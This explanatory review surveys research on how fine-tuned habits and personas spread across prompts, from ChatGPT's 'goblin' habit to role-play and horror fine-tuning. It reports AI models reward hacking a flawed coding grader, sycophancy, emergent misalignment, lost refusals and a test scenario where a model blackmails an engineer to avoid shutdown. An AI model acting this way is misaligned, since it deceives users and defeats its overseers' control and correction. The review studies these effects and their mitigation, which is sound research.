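ChatGPT once offered a personality called "Nerdy". Selecting it added a system prompt describing a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor, and OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train its models for this personality. The published excerpts from the prompt include a request for playful language but don't mention creatures. The models' use of creature words came mainly from the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to give answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher scores than answers to the same problems without those words.

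In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. The pattern was much clearer by GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions came from conversations without that personality.

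OpenAI tracked creature mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt to see whether training was spreading the habit. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To use invented numbers, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 10% to 20% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. So the habit spread, but it remained far more common in the role OpenAI had rewarded.

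OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model wrote more like them. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught the habit more directly. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI does not say how much of the spread came from this reuse and how much from the reward alone.

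OpenAI's fixes took a while to work. It withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction tells the model never to mention goblins or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

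A developer of horror models could create the same loop by accident. If a horror-trained model wrote the ordinary questions and answers in the next version's training data, the plain assistant would learn any dread in those answers, even if the developer had kept the horror stories under a separate prompt.

### Measuring how far a behaviour spreads

ChatGPT goes through many stages of training, so it is hard to tell which ones caused its habit of mentioning goblins. Zhao and colleagues taught small models the same habit under controlled conditions. They took user requests from Tülu 3's training data and had Qwen3-4B answer them as a nerdy mentor who always mentions goblins. One reply to a user who asked for the time in Perth included a reminder of "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

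They then fine-tuned models on these answers, with the same system prompt before every example. The prompt varied from one model to the next and could be as plain as "You are a helpful assistant." Afterwards they tested each model under its training prompt and under a range of others. The difference is what they call narrowness:

Δ = B(s<sub>train</sub>) − average of B(s) over the other prompts

Here B(s) is the share of answers that show the behaviour under prompt s, and s<sub>train</sub> is the training prompt. The average leaves out any prompt that asks for the behaviour. When they trained Qwen3-4B under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% on average under the others, so

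Δ = 56.0 − 39.4 = 16.6 percentage points

About 70% of the habit therefore carried over to other prompts, including those for a counsellor, a journalist, a secretary and a Python programmer, and one that used the Codex ban on creatures. Even more of the habit carried over in Llama 3.1 8B, with rates of 60.1% and 50.5% and a narrowness of 9.6 points.

A narrowness score means little without the rates behind it, because a model would score zero whether it never learned the behaviour or showed it everywhere. One behaviour that models learned well and showed everywhere was reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Qwen3-4B did this 69.0% of the time under the training prompt and 69.5% under the others.

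### Distance from the default persona

Zhao and colleagues propose that all of a model's roles share its default persona, and that each role adds something of its own. If the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the shared part and the behaviour spreads to other roles. If the persona is very different, fine-tuning mainly changes what is specific to that prompt.

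To measure how far a prompt lies from the default, they put it before 10,000 passages of web text and recorded the model's internal activity at the last token. They did this before any fine-tuning. The distance is

d(s) = average over middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))]

where μ(s) is the average activity under prompt s, and μ(default) is the average with no added system prompt.

They trained 120 models, one for each combination of two starting models, four behaviours and 15 training prompts. Besides goblins and reward hacking, the behaviours were short mathematical reasoning and sycophancy about a user's arithmetic. The roles in the prompts included a helpful assistant, a secretary, an angel and an artificial life form made by alchemists.

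The farther a training prompt lay from the default persona, the less the behaviour spread. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 would mean that the points fell on a straight rising line. (The paper's abstract words the relation the other way round, as a correlation between narrowness and similarity, but its results show one with distance.)

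Correlations of this size leave about half the variation unexplained for Qwen and nearly two-thirds for Llama. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend using distance to compare training prompts, not to predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

The correlation also fits the view that fine-tuning ties habits to cues. One of the 15 prompts was a string of random characters and words, which describes no persona. An unusual prompt may be both far from the default and easy for a model to recognise, so the model could learn to mention goblins whenever that prompt is present, without needing a hierarchy of personas.

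*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives more direct support for the idea that the default persona plays a role. It tests whether a special word in the training prompt can absorb an unwanted trait. The trait still appeared to some extent without the word, and more so in models whose activity, with no system prompt, had moved further in a direction associated with recklessness. The rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.94 across six combinations of model and task. Each correlation covers only six versions of the training, so the exact figures are uncertain, but all the correlations are positive.

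### Where the trained habit sits

If roles share a default persona, its influence might show up in a part of the input common to every role, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which stays the same when the system prompt changes. Zhao and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces a model's internal activity at chosen tokens to see how its answers change.

They ran the same input through a fine-tuned model and the original model. They copied the original's activity into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, either at the tokens around the system prompt or at the assistant marker. If this made the trained behaviour less common, the replaced activity must have contributed to that behaviour.

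In models that mentioned goblins mainly under their training prompt, patching around the system prompt greatly reduced the mentions, while patching the assistant marker had little effect. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", whose goblin mentions spread widely to other prompts, showed the opposite pattern. In the reward-hacking model trained under the same prompt, patching the assistant marker at one middle layer reduced the behaviour from 72% to 46%. Both behaviours depended more on the assistant marker in models where they had spread more widely.

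This matters for fiction models because many of them write stories in the ordinary assistant turn, after the same marker that comes before an adviser's answer. DreamGen's separate "writer" turn could help keep a genre from becoming associated with that marker. The idea is plausible, but confirming it would require a similar patching experiment on a fiction model.

### The effect of earlier training

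Zhao and colleagues used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as one of their training prompts. When they trained Qwen3-4B on goblins under it, the narrowness was 61.9 points, so the habit stayed largely with the prompt, whereas in ChatGPT it spread. The two cases differ in model size and training method, and ChatGPT's models had been through many more rounds of training.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of earlier training by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B in two stages, first with no system prompt and then under another prompt. For cases where both stages taught the same behaviour, the table shows how often it appeared under prompts other than the second-stage one.

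| Behaviour | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Reward hacking | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

The first stage alone put goblins in 46.4% of answers, so part of this result is unsurprising. But the second stage raised the figure to 68.0%, whereas the same training on a fresh model had produced almost no goblins under other prompts. The first stage seems to have let the effect of the second spread to other prompts.

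The effect also occurred when the two stages taught different behaviours. Sycophancy training had a narrowness of 20.7 points on a fresh model and 7.4 points on a model first trained to mention goblins. The goblin training had moved the later training prompts closer to the default in the model's internal activity, as the theory predicts.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to bring the nerdy-mentor prompt closer to the default by training the model under that prompt to respond to 8,000 pieces of web text as it would have with no system prompt. They then trained it on each behaviour under the nerdy-mentor prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblin mentions.

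This experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but it has two weaknesses. First, as a control, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to respond under one unrelated prompt as it would under another. This barely changed the distance between the nerdy-mentor prompt and the default, yet the narrowness of sycophancy still fell to 16.9, so extra training of any kind may account for part of the drop. Second, a model that learns to respond as if a prompt were absent may also learn to ignore that prompt, which would make it a weaker cue. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the prompt's relation to the default has a causal effect, but it doesn't show that this is a relation between personas.

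For fiction models, the order of training could matter a lot. A developer might first train a model on horror stories with no system prompt, then on horror role-play under a narrator prompt. The earlier stories could help traits learned in the role-play carry over when the model is prompted as an adviser, even if training on the role-play alone would have limited them to the narrator prompt.

### Roles that forbid the trained behaviour

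A housing company could also tell its adviser directly not to write horror. Zhao and colleagues gave a safety prompt to a model trained to accept harmful requests, which cut its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%. The original model's rate was zero. But the prompt asked for a one-word answer, ACCEPT or REFUSE, which may be easier to control than the tone of several paragraphs.

A prohibition was much less effective against reward hacking that the model had learned through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flawed grader, which accepted wrong solutions if the model also supplied a test that always passed. The training prompt gave the model the role of an expert Python programmer. The original model never exploited the flaw. The trained model did so in 49.8% of its answers under the programmer prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not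 to. That difference is within the variation between training runs, so the prohibition had no visible effect.

By contrast, almost any text before a question weakened Tülu 3's habit of denying true claims. The difference is possibly because reinforcement learning had rewarded the coding exploit directly. Zhao and colleagues prevented nearly all of this exploitation by penalizing changes to the default persona during training, which also suggests that the problem lay in what the model had learned rather than in the wording of the ban.

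Horror could be harder to forbid than goblins or a coding exploit because it is harder to define. A system prompt can ban mentions of ghosts, but the model, acting as an adviser, can still frighten a tenant by describing limescale as something that has been growing for months. A ban on alarming language might prevent this, but it could also discourage the model from giving a necessary warning about gas.

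### Characters that developers train to last

Some developers want a trait to survive a change of prompt. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the recipe that Sturgeon and colleagues later used on historical figures. Their own experiments covered 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and remorseful assistants, in three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The training has three steps:

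1. The researchers write about ten first-person statements describing the character.
2. A larger model answers users' messages in character, and the small model learns to prefer these answers to its own plain ones.
3. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on them.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the trained character persisted when a model was told to drop it. They gave the models 500 user messages with an added instruction to stop any act. One version of the instruction was to ignore role-play and respond in a way true to the model's "real identity". They then used a classifier to identify the persona from each answer. Models that had received their persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. On average, the classifier recognised the trained characters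 better than those produced by a system prompt or by steering the model's internal activity.

The trained characters also persisted when the conversation began out of character. The original model wrote a plain answer to a user's message, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B. Without the third step of training, in which the model writes about itself in character, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. That step therefore seems to strengthen a model's persona, which would be undesirable if a company later wanted to use a horror narrator as an adviser.

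The instructions in these tests told the models to stop acting but did not give them another role. If training has made sarcasm part of the default persona, a model asked for its real identity could reasonably answer with sarcasm. A home-safety prompt describes a specific job with its own style, so it might suppress a trained character better than these instructions did.

The traits that survived also mostly affected the model's manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the poetic version of Llama wrote about rivers carving stone but still didn't help the user find any. The training had less obvious effects on character too. Although the written statements described only the desired traits, the models became less inclined to show opposing ones. Training a narrator to be ominous might similarly make it less inclined to be calm, which the adviser needs to be.

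Whether a trained trait survives a new role can also depend on what the role requires. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as honesty and caution about risk in an OpenAI model. They then added persona prompts before questions about physical and mental health, and compared the model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

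| Persona prompt | Score with ordinary training | Score with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

Higher scores mean better behaviour. The harmful role lowered the trait-trained model's score less than half as much as the other model's. The careful role raised both scores by about 0.09, so the training had not made the model generally less responsive to roles.

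If horror training has made dread part of the model's default persona, a prompt for a calm adviser may meet similar resistance, because it goes against a trained trait. But OpenAI's other training also encourages honesty and caution, and it would not reinforce dread in the same way. The model's original training as a helpful assistant should also make the calm role easier to adopt.

### Roles that bring a trait out

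A change of role can also reveal a trait that the default persona rarely shows. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the open model Kimi K2.6 on 8,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. The helper was polite and useful in half of the stories and dismissive in the other half. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained versions with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn.

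In ordinary chats with no system prompt, the model showed the helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became the more common of the two. Fine-tuning had taught the model both quirks, and the role affected which one appeared.

The switch could also be gradual. In another set of stories, one helper was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended each reply in French. The researchers wrote system prompts that gave the model these features one at a time. Once the model had two of them, the sarcastic helper's quirk was more common than the ordinary helper's, and with all three, the ordinary helper's quirk almost disappeared. Prompts for some other roles, such as a saboteur or a friendly peer, had weaker effects. They mostly suppressed the helpful character's quirk but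 didn't bring out the other character's as strongly.

A professional prompt may therefore bring out some traits learned from horror fiction, even if it suppresses the narrator's voice. Doctors, caretakers and repairmen in horror stories often dismiss a strange noise or fail to find its cause, and a prompt for a home-safety adviser could make the model respond like them. This is only an inference. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, where thousands of stories repeated the same quirk, because such characters in real horror fiction are sometimes right.

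### Horror data with and without a narrator prompt

If a developer fine-tunes a model on horror with no system prompt, the training takes place under the default persona, and the work of Zhao and colleagues suggests that whatever the model learns will spread widely. If a horror habit spread as much as goblins did in Qwen3-4B under "You are a helpful assistant", a habit that appeared in 50% of answers under the training prompt would appear in about 35% under other prompts, possibly including the adviser's prompt.

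That figure is probably too high for most horror datasets. The goblin data inserted goblins into answers to all kinds of questions, while horror data usually consists of scenes that a user requested. The request is part of the context and might confine the horror as a distant system prompt does. Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts and leave open whether their findings apply when a user's wording or a document sets the context. Horror is therefore most likely to spread widely when the training data answers neutral requests with horror.

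If every training example has a system prompt such as "You are the narrator of a gothic horror story," the horror should mostly stay with the narrator, because that persona is probably much farther from the default. A vaguer prompt, such as one for a skilled writing assistant, would probably be closer to the default and let more of the horror carry over to other roles. The developer could check this before training by measuring how far each prompted persona is from the default in the original model.

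Harmful behavior trained under one prompt can appear under very different prompts, especially if the training data contains bad advice. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice under a prompt that cast it as an alchemist's artificial creature. On general questions outside finance, 67.0% of its answers were misaligned under that prompt and 27.7% under other prompts. When the training prompt gave only a meaningless session number, the figures were 57.1% and 48.8%, so the persona confined the misalignment better than the number did. Horror stories don't normally offer advice to the user, so training on them may have milder effects.

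These experiments used no fiction, and their models had 4 and 8 billion weights. The goblins in ChatGPT show that a trait can also spread in a much larger model, but they don't show whether a larger model would separate a narrator from an adviser more reliably or learn a more general lesson from the same stories.

The wording of the adviser prompt could also make the model write like the narrator again. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on bad behaviour under a system prompt that made it acceptable. The models behaved well in standard tests, but prompts of a similar form could trigger the bad behaviour, even when they had the opposite meaning. "You are a calm home-safety adviser" has the same form as "You are the narrator of a gothic horror story." The model might therefore show no horror without a system prompt but show some once the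 company gives it the adviser's role.

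## Whether stories change a model as much as chat answers do

Chat answers usually change a model's behaviour as an assistant more than stories do, even when both contain the same dark material. Stories about AI systems may be an exception. The difference matters because most of the experiments described so far trained models on answers, such as bad advice or replies full of goblins, while a horror fine-tune might use novels, scenes written on request or in-character chat.

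### Web pages about villains

Vetter and colleagues asked what kind of pretraining text gives rise to emergent misalignment, and whether training on that text alone could cause it. They first trained pairs of models, one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and the other on good advice in the same field. Across four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, the harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, and the good advice produced almost none. They then compared the two models in each pair and found internal features that could cause misalignment when strengthened.

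Vetter and colleagues then traced 23 of these features to text. Because the four models' training data is unpublished, they used a million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, from an open pretraining collection. For each feature, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activity across the page.

Some of the top pages described villains, including characters on fan sites. Others, such as first-person accounts of abuse, dealt with domination and coercive control. Features linked to sarcasm activated on mocking pages about many subjects. Horror fiction contains many villains and captives, so it would probably activate some of the same features. But the fact that a feature activates on a page doesn't show that such pages created the feature, or that training on them would make a model misbehave.

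### The same material as pages and as answers

To test that, Vetter and colleagues made two datasets from the top pages for three of the features. For the first, a model wrote a user request that each page could plausibly answer, as developers do with backtranslated books. They then told GPT-4o mini to remove menus, adverts and other web debris but leave the content and tone alone. For the second, they told GPT-4o mini to use each page only as a starting point for a new question and answer, keeping any dark tone and adding no warnings.

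They also built both kinds of dataset from randomly chosen pages. The table gives the results for 1,000 examples at the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, top pages | 2.29% | 73.33% | 4.58% | 32.08% |
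| Human-written, random pages | 3.75% | 66.25% | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Machine-written, from top pages | 6.25% | 16.25% | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Machine-written, from random pages | 3.75% | 9.17% | 3.96% | 8.75% |

The highest misalignment rate from any run on the cleaned-up top pages was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When trained on half as many pages at a tenth of the learning rate, Gemma 3 stayed mostly coherent, but only 0.83% of its answers were misaligned. The machine-written pairs raised the highest rate to 10.42% while keeping the model coherent, but this is still well below the 25% to 35% that harmful advice had produced in Gemma 3.

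The results for human-written text are harder to interpret because many answers were incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, about 9% were misaligned after training on the top pages and about 11% after training on random ones. General damage to the model therefore seems a better explanation than villainous content. In Gemma 3, however, the top pages produced a higher rate of misalignment than random pages, so human-written text about villains may have a small effect of its own.

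The random pages also help to separate the effect of content from that of form. Machine-written pairs based on random pages produced some misalignment, but pairs based on the top pages produced more. Pooling results from two models and two learning rates, Vetter and colleagues estimate that the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the top pages as with the random pages. They caution that each condition used one training run and eight test questions. Only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant by itself.

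In another control, the user's turn said "Tell me about this" and the assistant's turn contained an unedited page. Models trained this way often produced text resembling web pages instead of an answer. Yet 21 of the 23 features became more active after training on their own top pages. The training moved the models' internal activity in the expected direction without producing coherent misaligned answers.

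Vetter and colleagues also swapped the machine-written datasets between models. Gemma 2's misalignment rate was 10.83% (with 5.00% incoherent answers) when they trained it on pairs from the pages that activated Gemma 3's feature, and 7.08% with pairs from its own feature's pages. Gemma 3's rate was only 5.83% with Gemma 2's pairs. The Gemma 3 feature had the clearest connection to villains, while the Gemma 2 feature responded to rousing calls for collective action, so the material about villains had the larger effect in both models.

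### Answer format or machine-written wording

These results don't show exactly why the machine-written pairs had more effect. Both main datasets already used the instruction-response format, so putting a page in the assistant's turn wasn't enough to produce the larger effect. Unlike the pages, the new answers replied to a question as an assistant would, and a language model wrote them. Vetter and colleagues leave open which of these two differences matters more, and suggest testing human-written answers that cover the same material.

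Another possible cause is a difference in the prompts used to build the datasets. When a model wrote a request for an existing page, the request had to match the page's tone, so a dark page got a question that invited a dark answer. When GPT-4o mini wrote a new pair, the question only had to be natural and conversational. In the security-course control, training on insecure code did little broad damage when users had asked for the code. Dark answers may likewise change the assistant more when they follow ordinary questions than when users invite them.

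Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role rather than create a new one. If so, training on fluent, sinister answers would efficiently make that connection, whereas training on web pages in the assistant's turn might mostly teach the model to write web pages.

OpenAI's work on GPT-4o provides some evidence that the wording of training data affects how fine-tuning changes a model. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written maths solutions, general answers and code, misalignment and incoherence appeared together, sometimes after only five to ten training steps. Among models with less than 5% incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

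They think this was probably not emergent misalignment. Harmful datasets gave only slightly higher rates than harmless ones, and not consistently. The "toxic persona" feature, which had been strongly active after training on machine-written bad advice, was not very active here.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o minimally edit the answers in four of the datasets. Many of the edits were hard to notice, but models trained on the edited versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. In Vetter and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, machine wording made models more misaligned. One explanation that fits both results is that a model can learn from text similar to its own writing without losing coherence, and what it learns depends on whether the content is harmless or harmful. Neither experiment tested this directly.

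Damage from unfamiliar text can still be dangerous. One model trained only on ordinary Python functions gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent answers 8% of the time. When a user said a pan of oil was on fire, it correctly warned against using water, but then said flour could help calm the flames, even though flour can catch fire. A home-safety adviser fine-tuned on novels might make a similar mistake without having learned anything sinister from them, so testers should measure incoherence as well as harm.

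Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human writing, especially if the text is more clearly malicious, and their datasets contained no novels. Still, the two studies suggest that training on a few thousand pages of human-written horror is more likely to make an assistant perform poorly than behave maliciously. Horror stories written by another language model could be riskier.

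### Text to consult and behaviour to continue

A related experiment varied the prompt instead of training the model. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports in two ways. One version presented them as the assistant's answers to earlier questions, followed by a space for the next answer. The other presented the same words as excerpts from documents the model could consult.

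The researchers then asked 64 other questions, many about unrelated topics. For investments, the examples of assistant behaviour raised the misalignment rate by 30.0 percentage points more than the documents did. For sports, the difference was 31.6 points. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

In further tests with the investment answers, Liu and colleagues found that the question-and-answer layout did not cause the misalignment. The layout had no effect when they labelled the examples as bad answers or as someone else's. But misalignment rose from zero to 68.0% when they told the model to continue the documents' style and attitude. The same instruction produced no misalignment in a separate test with safe documents of matching length. The harmful effect therefore required both harmful text and a reason to treat it as behaviour to continue.

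Chat answers have more influence than stories, possibly in part because an example in the assistant's turn shows what the assistant does, while a novel shows what a novelist wrote. The comparison is imperfect, because training makes a model predict a novel's next word whether or not anyone presents the novel as an example to follow. Still, text can be labelled with different speakers, and the label affected one of the models Liu and colleagues tested. When they told Grok 4.1 to continue harmful investment advice, 35.2% of its answers were misaligned if the advice came from earlier assistant turns, but less than 2% were if it came from a software tool. Gemini followed the advice from both sources.

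Liu and colleagues found no difference between examples and documents in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Smaller open models mostly refused to follow the harmful pattern or became incoherent. A separate turn for fiction, like the "writer" turn in DreamGen's model, might therefore protect some models more than others.

In four comparisons where the model was directly instructed to continue the harmful text, a system prompt that marked the text as untrusted evidence reduced misalignment from 40–56% to zero. A housing company can't protect a fine-tuned adviser in quite the same way, because the effects of its horror training are in the weights, not in a passage of the conversation that a prompt could mark as untrusted.

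### Characters who answer in the assistant's place

In-character chat has several of the features that made training data more influential in these experiments. The character speaks in the assistant's turn, answers a user directly and often uses words written by another model. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how such training affects safety. They fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each on a different character from RoleBench, a collection of role-play data largely produced by language models.

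The model refused 98.46% of 520 harmful requests before the training, and the 95 copies refused 74.78% on average afterwards. The copy trained on Po, the hero of the film *Kung Fu Panda*, used his playful manner to justify a harmful action, which is why the paper's title refers to him.

How much safety a model lost depended heavily on the character. Among ten characters examined more closely, the model trained on Queen Catherine, a wise and compassionate ruler, refused 94.0% of harmful requests, and the one trained on the physicist Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. The model trained on Gaston, the vain hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The model trained on Freddy Krueger, who murders people in their dreams in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused the fewest, 23.5%.

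This may be the closest published result to training a model on horror. All ten models had role-play training, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the gap between Krueger and Queen Catherine. The gap also fits Su and colleagues' finding that training on an evil character's answers misaligns a model more than training on incorrect advice does.

Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from giving good advice. A model that would help someone build a weapon might still tell a tenant what to do about a gas leak. Zhao, Hu and colleagues studied safety in role-play and left other uses, such as healthcare and law, to future work. Their results therefore don't show how the Krueger model would behave if a system prompt made it a home-safety adviser.

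### Limiting the damage from role-play training

Zhao, Hu and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). It first identifies training examples that could weaken safety for a particular character. To do so, it runs the original model with two system prompts. One describes the character, and the other adds instructions to be dishonest and ignore moral and legal limits. SaRFT compares how strongly each prompt raises the probability of a training answer. The original model's unprompted probability cancels out of that comparison, so the method flags an answer y to a request x when

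p(y | s<sub>unsafe</sub>, x) > p(y | s<sub>role</sub>, x)

where s<sub>role</sub> and s<sub>unsafe</sub> are the two system prompts. In other words, the answer suits an unscrupulous version of the character better than the ordinary version. The method flagged about 40% of the examples for Krueger and 20% for Hawking.

SaRFT doesn't remove the flagged examples. It trains the model on the whole dataset while penalising changes from the original model's behaviour on the flagged part:

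L = L<sub>role</sub> + λL<sub>KL</sub>

Here L<sub>role</sub> is the usual training error, L<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original's on the flagged examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that models refused after full fine-tuning, across ten characters and three sets of requests.

| Model | Before role-play training | After ordinary role-play training | After SaRFT |
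|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

After SaRFT, the models played their characters about as well as after ordinary training. Llama's average role-play score rose from 21.5 to 26.6 with ordinary training and to 26.9 with SaRFT. SaRFT protected less completely against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Llama resisted them 78.8% of the time originally, 46.1% after ordinary role-play training and 62.5% after SaRFT.

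Much of the benefit came from the penalty rather than the choice of examples. When Zhao, Hu and colleagues applied the same penalty to randomly chosen examples, Llama refused 82.9% of harmful requests, achieving about 70% of SaRFT's improvement over ordinary training. A developer of a horror model could therefore benefit from keeping its behaviour close to the original model's on part of the data, even without a good way to find the risky examples.

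Stories that misalign a model may be difficult to identify by reading them. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that fiction and role-play data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

### Stories in which AI systems behave well

Stories can also improve a model's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model working as an agent at a company learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail him.

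Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's safety training, which was mostly chat, didn't adequately cover such situations, so the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. In one test that supports this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

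To change those expectations, they had a model write clearly fictional stories about AI systems that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They then trained a base model on the stories, followed by ordinary chat. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained on the chat alone, although the stories did not feature blackmail. A larger dataset that combined stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

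The larger dataset included about 12,000 stories, many about ordinary but difficult conversations. The stories described the AI character's reasoning and emotions as well as its actions. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which part of the stories mattered, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked.

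The better format may depend on what the model is supposed to learn. Kutasov and colleagues turned some of the documents about Claude's values into questions and answers, and found that the documents taught facts about the constitution better than the questions and answers did. They suggest that models learn facts from documents during pretraining and learn how to use them from chat.

Chat changed behaviour very efficiently, though. Training on only 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on a set of three tests from 22% to about 1%. The first story experiment used 14 million tokens. The experiments began with different models and used different mixtures of tests, so they don't give an exact comparison of the two formats.

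### When fiction is too diluted

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of text about AI more directly by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, about 1% of this text was extra machine-written documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly. These included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction passages. The researchers then gave the models scenarios in which an AI had to choose between a good action and a bad one.

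| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the extra documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Normal amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect than examples of bad behaviour, and only the good examples changed the results on other scenarios. Models trained with good examples still behaved better after chat training. When instructed in the system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, they made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained without good examples.

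Fiction fine-tuning takes place late in a model's development, so timing matters for the comparison. When Tice and colleagues added the documents about bad behaviour only at the very end of base-model training, the rate of bad choices rose to 73.5%. After chat training and with the same system prompt, it was still 43%. Dark text may therefore have more influence in a final round of training than when scattered through pretraining.

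Long stories about good AI systems were much less effective than the other documents. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues added a friendly AI companion to out-of-copyright fiction such as *Huckleberry Finn*. In another, they used nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character identified by a special token. They suspect that too much of the text was about scenery, plot and other characters. The stories were also less similar to the test scenarios, and the models may have been too small to apply the stories' lessons to other situations.

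These differences may explain why fiction worked better for Kutasov and colleagues. Their stories concentrated on an AI character's decisions, and their models were probably more capable. *Story Imprinting*, in which a model picked up verbal quirks from fictional helpers, also used short stories that repeated the same situation. By contrast, most of a horror novel has nothing to do with how to answer a request for help.

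### Horror stories without AI characters

Tice and colleagues found that even documents about AI had fairly narrow effects, barely changing the base models' scores for broad personality traits such as extraversion and neuroticism. Horror novels rarely feature an AI assistant, so they may affect these traits even less. This is mildly reassuring for a company worried that horror novels will make its adviser gloomy in every conversation.

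If Kutasov and colleagues are right that models fall back on familiar stories, a model acting as an adviser could still respond to a tenant's account of the boiler by continuing a horror plot. But questions about boilers are more ordinary than threats of shutdown, so assistant training probably covers them much better.

Novels could also teach false facts. *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on documents explicitly labelled as fictional still tended to treat the documents' main claims as true, identifying them as fictional only about 9% of the time. A method that altered the training updates instead of the text raised that rate to about 91%.

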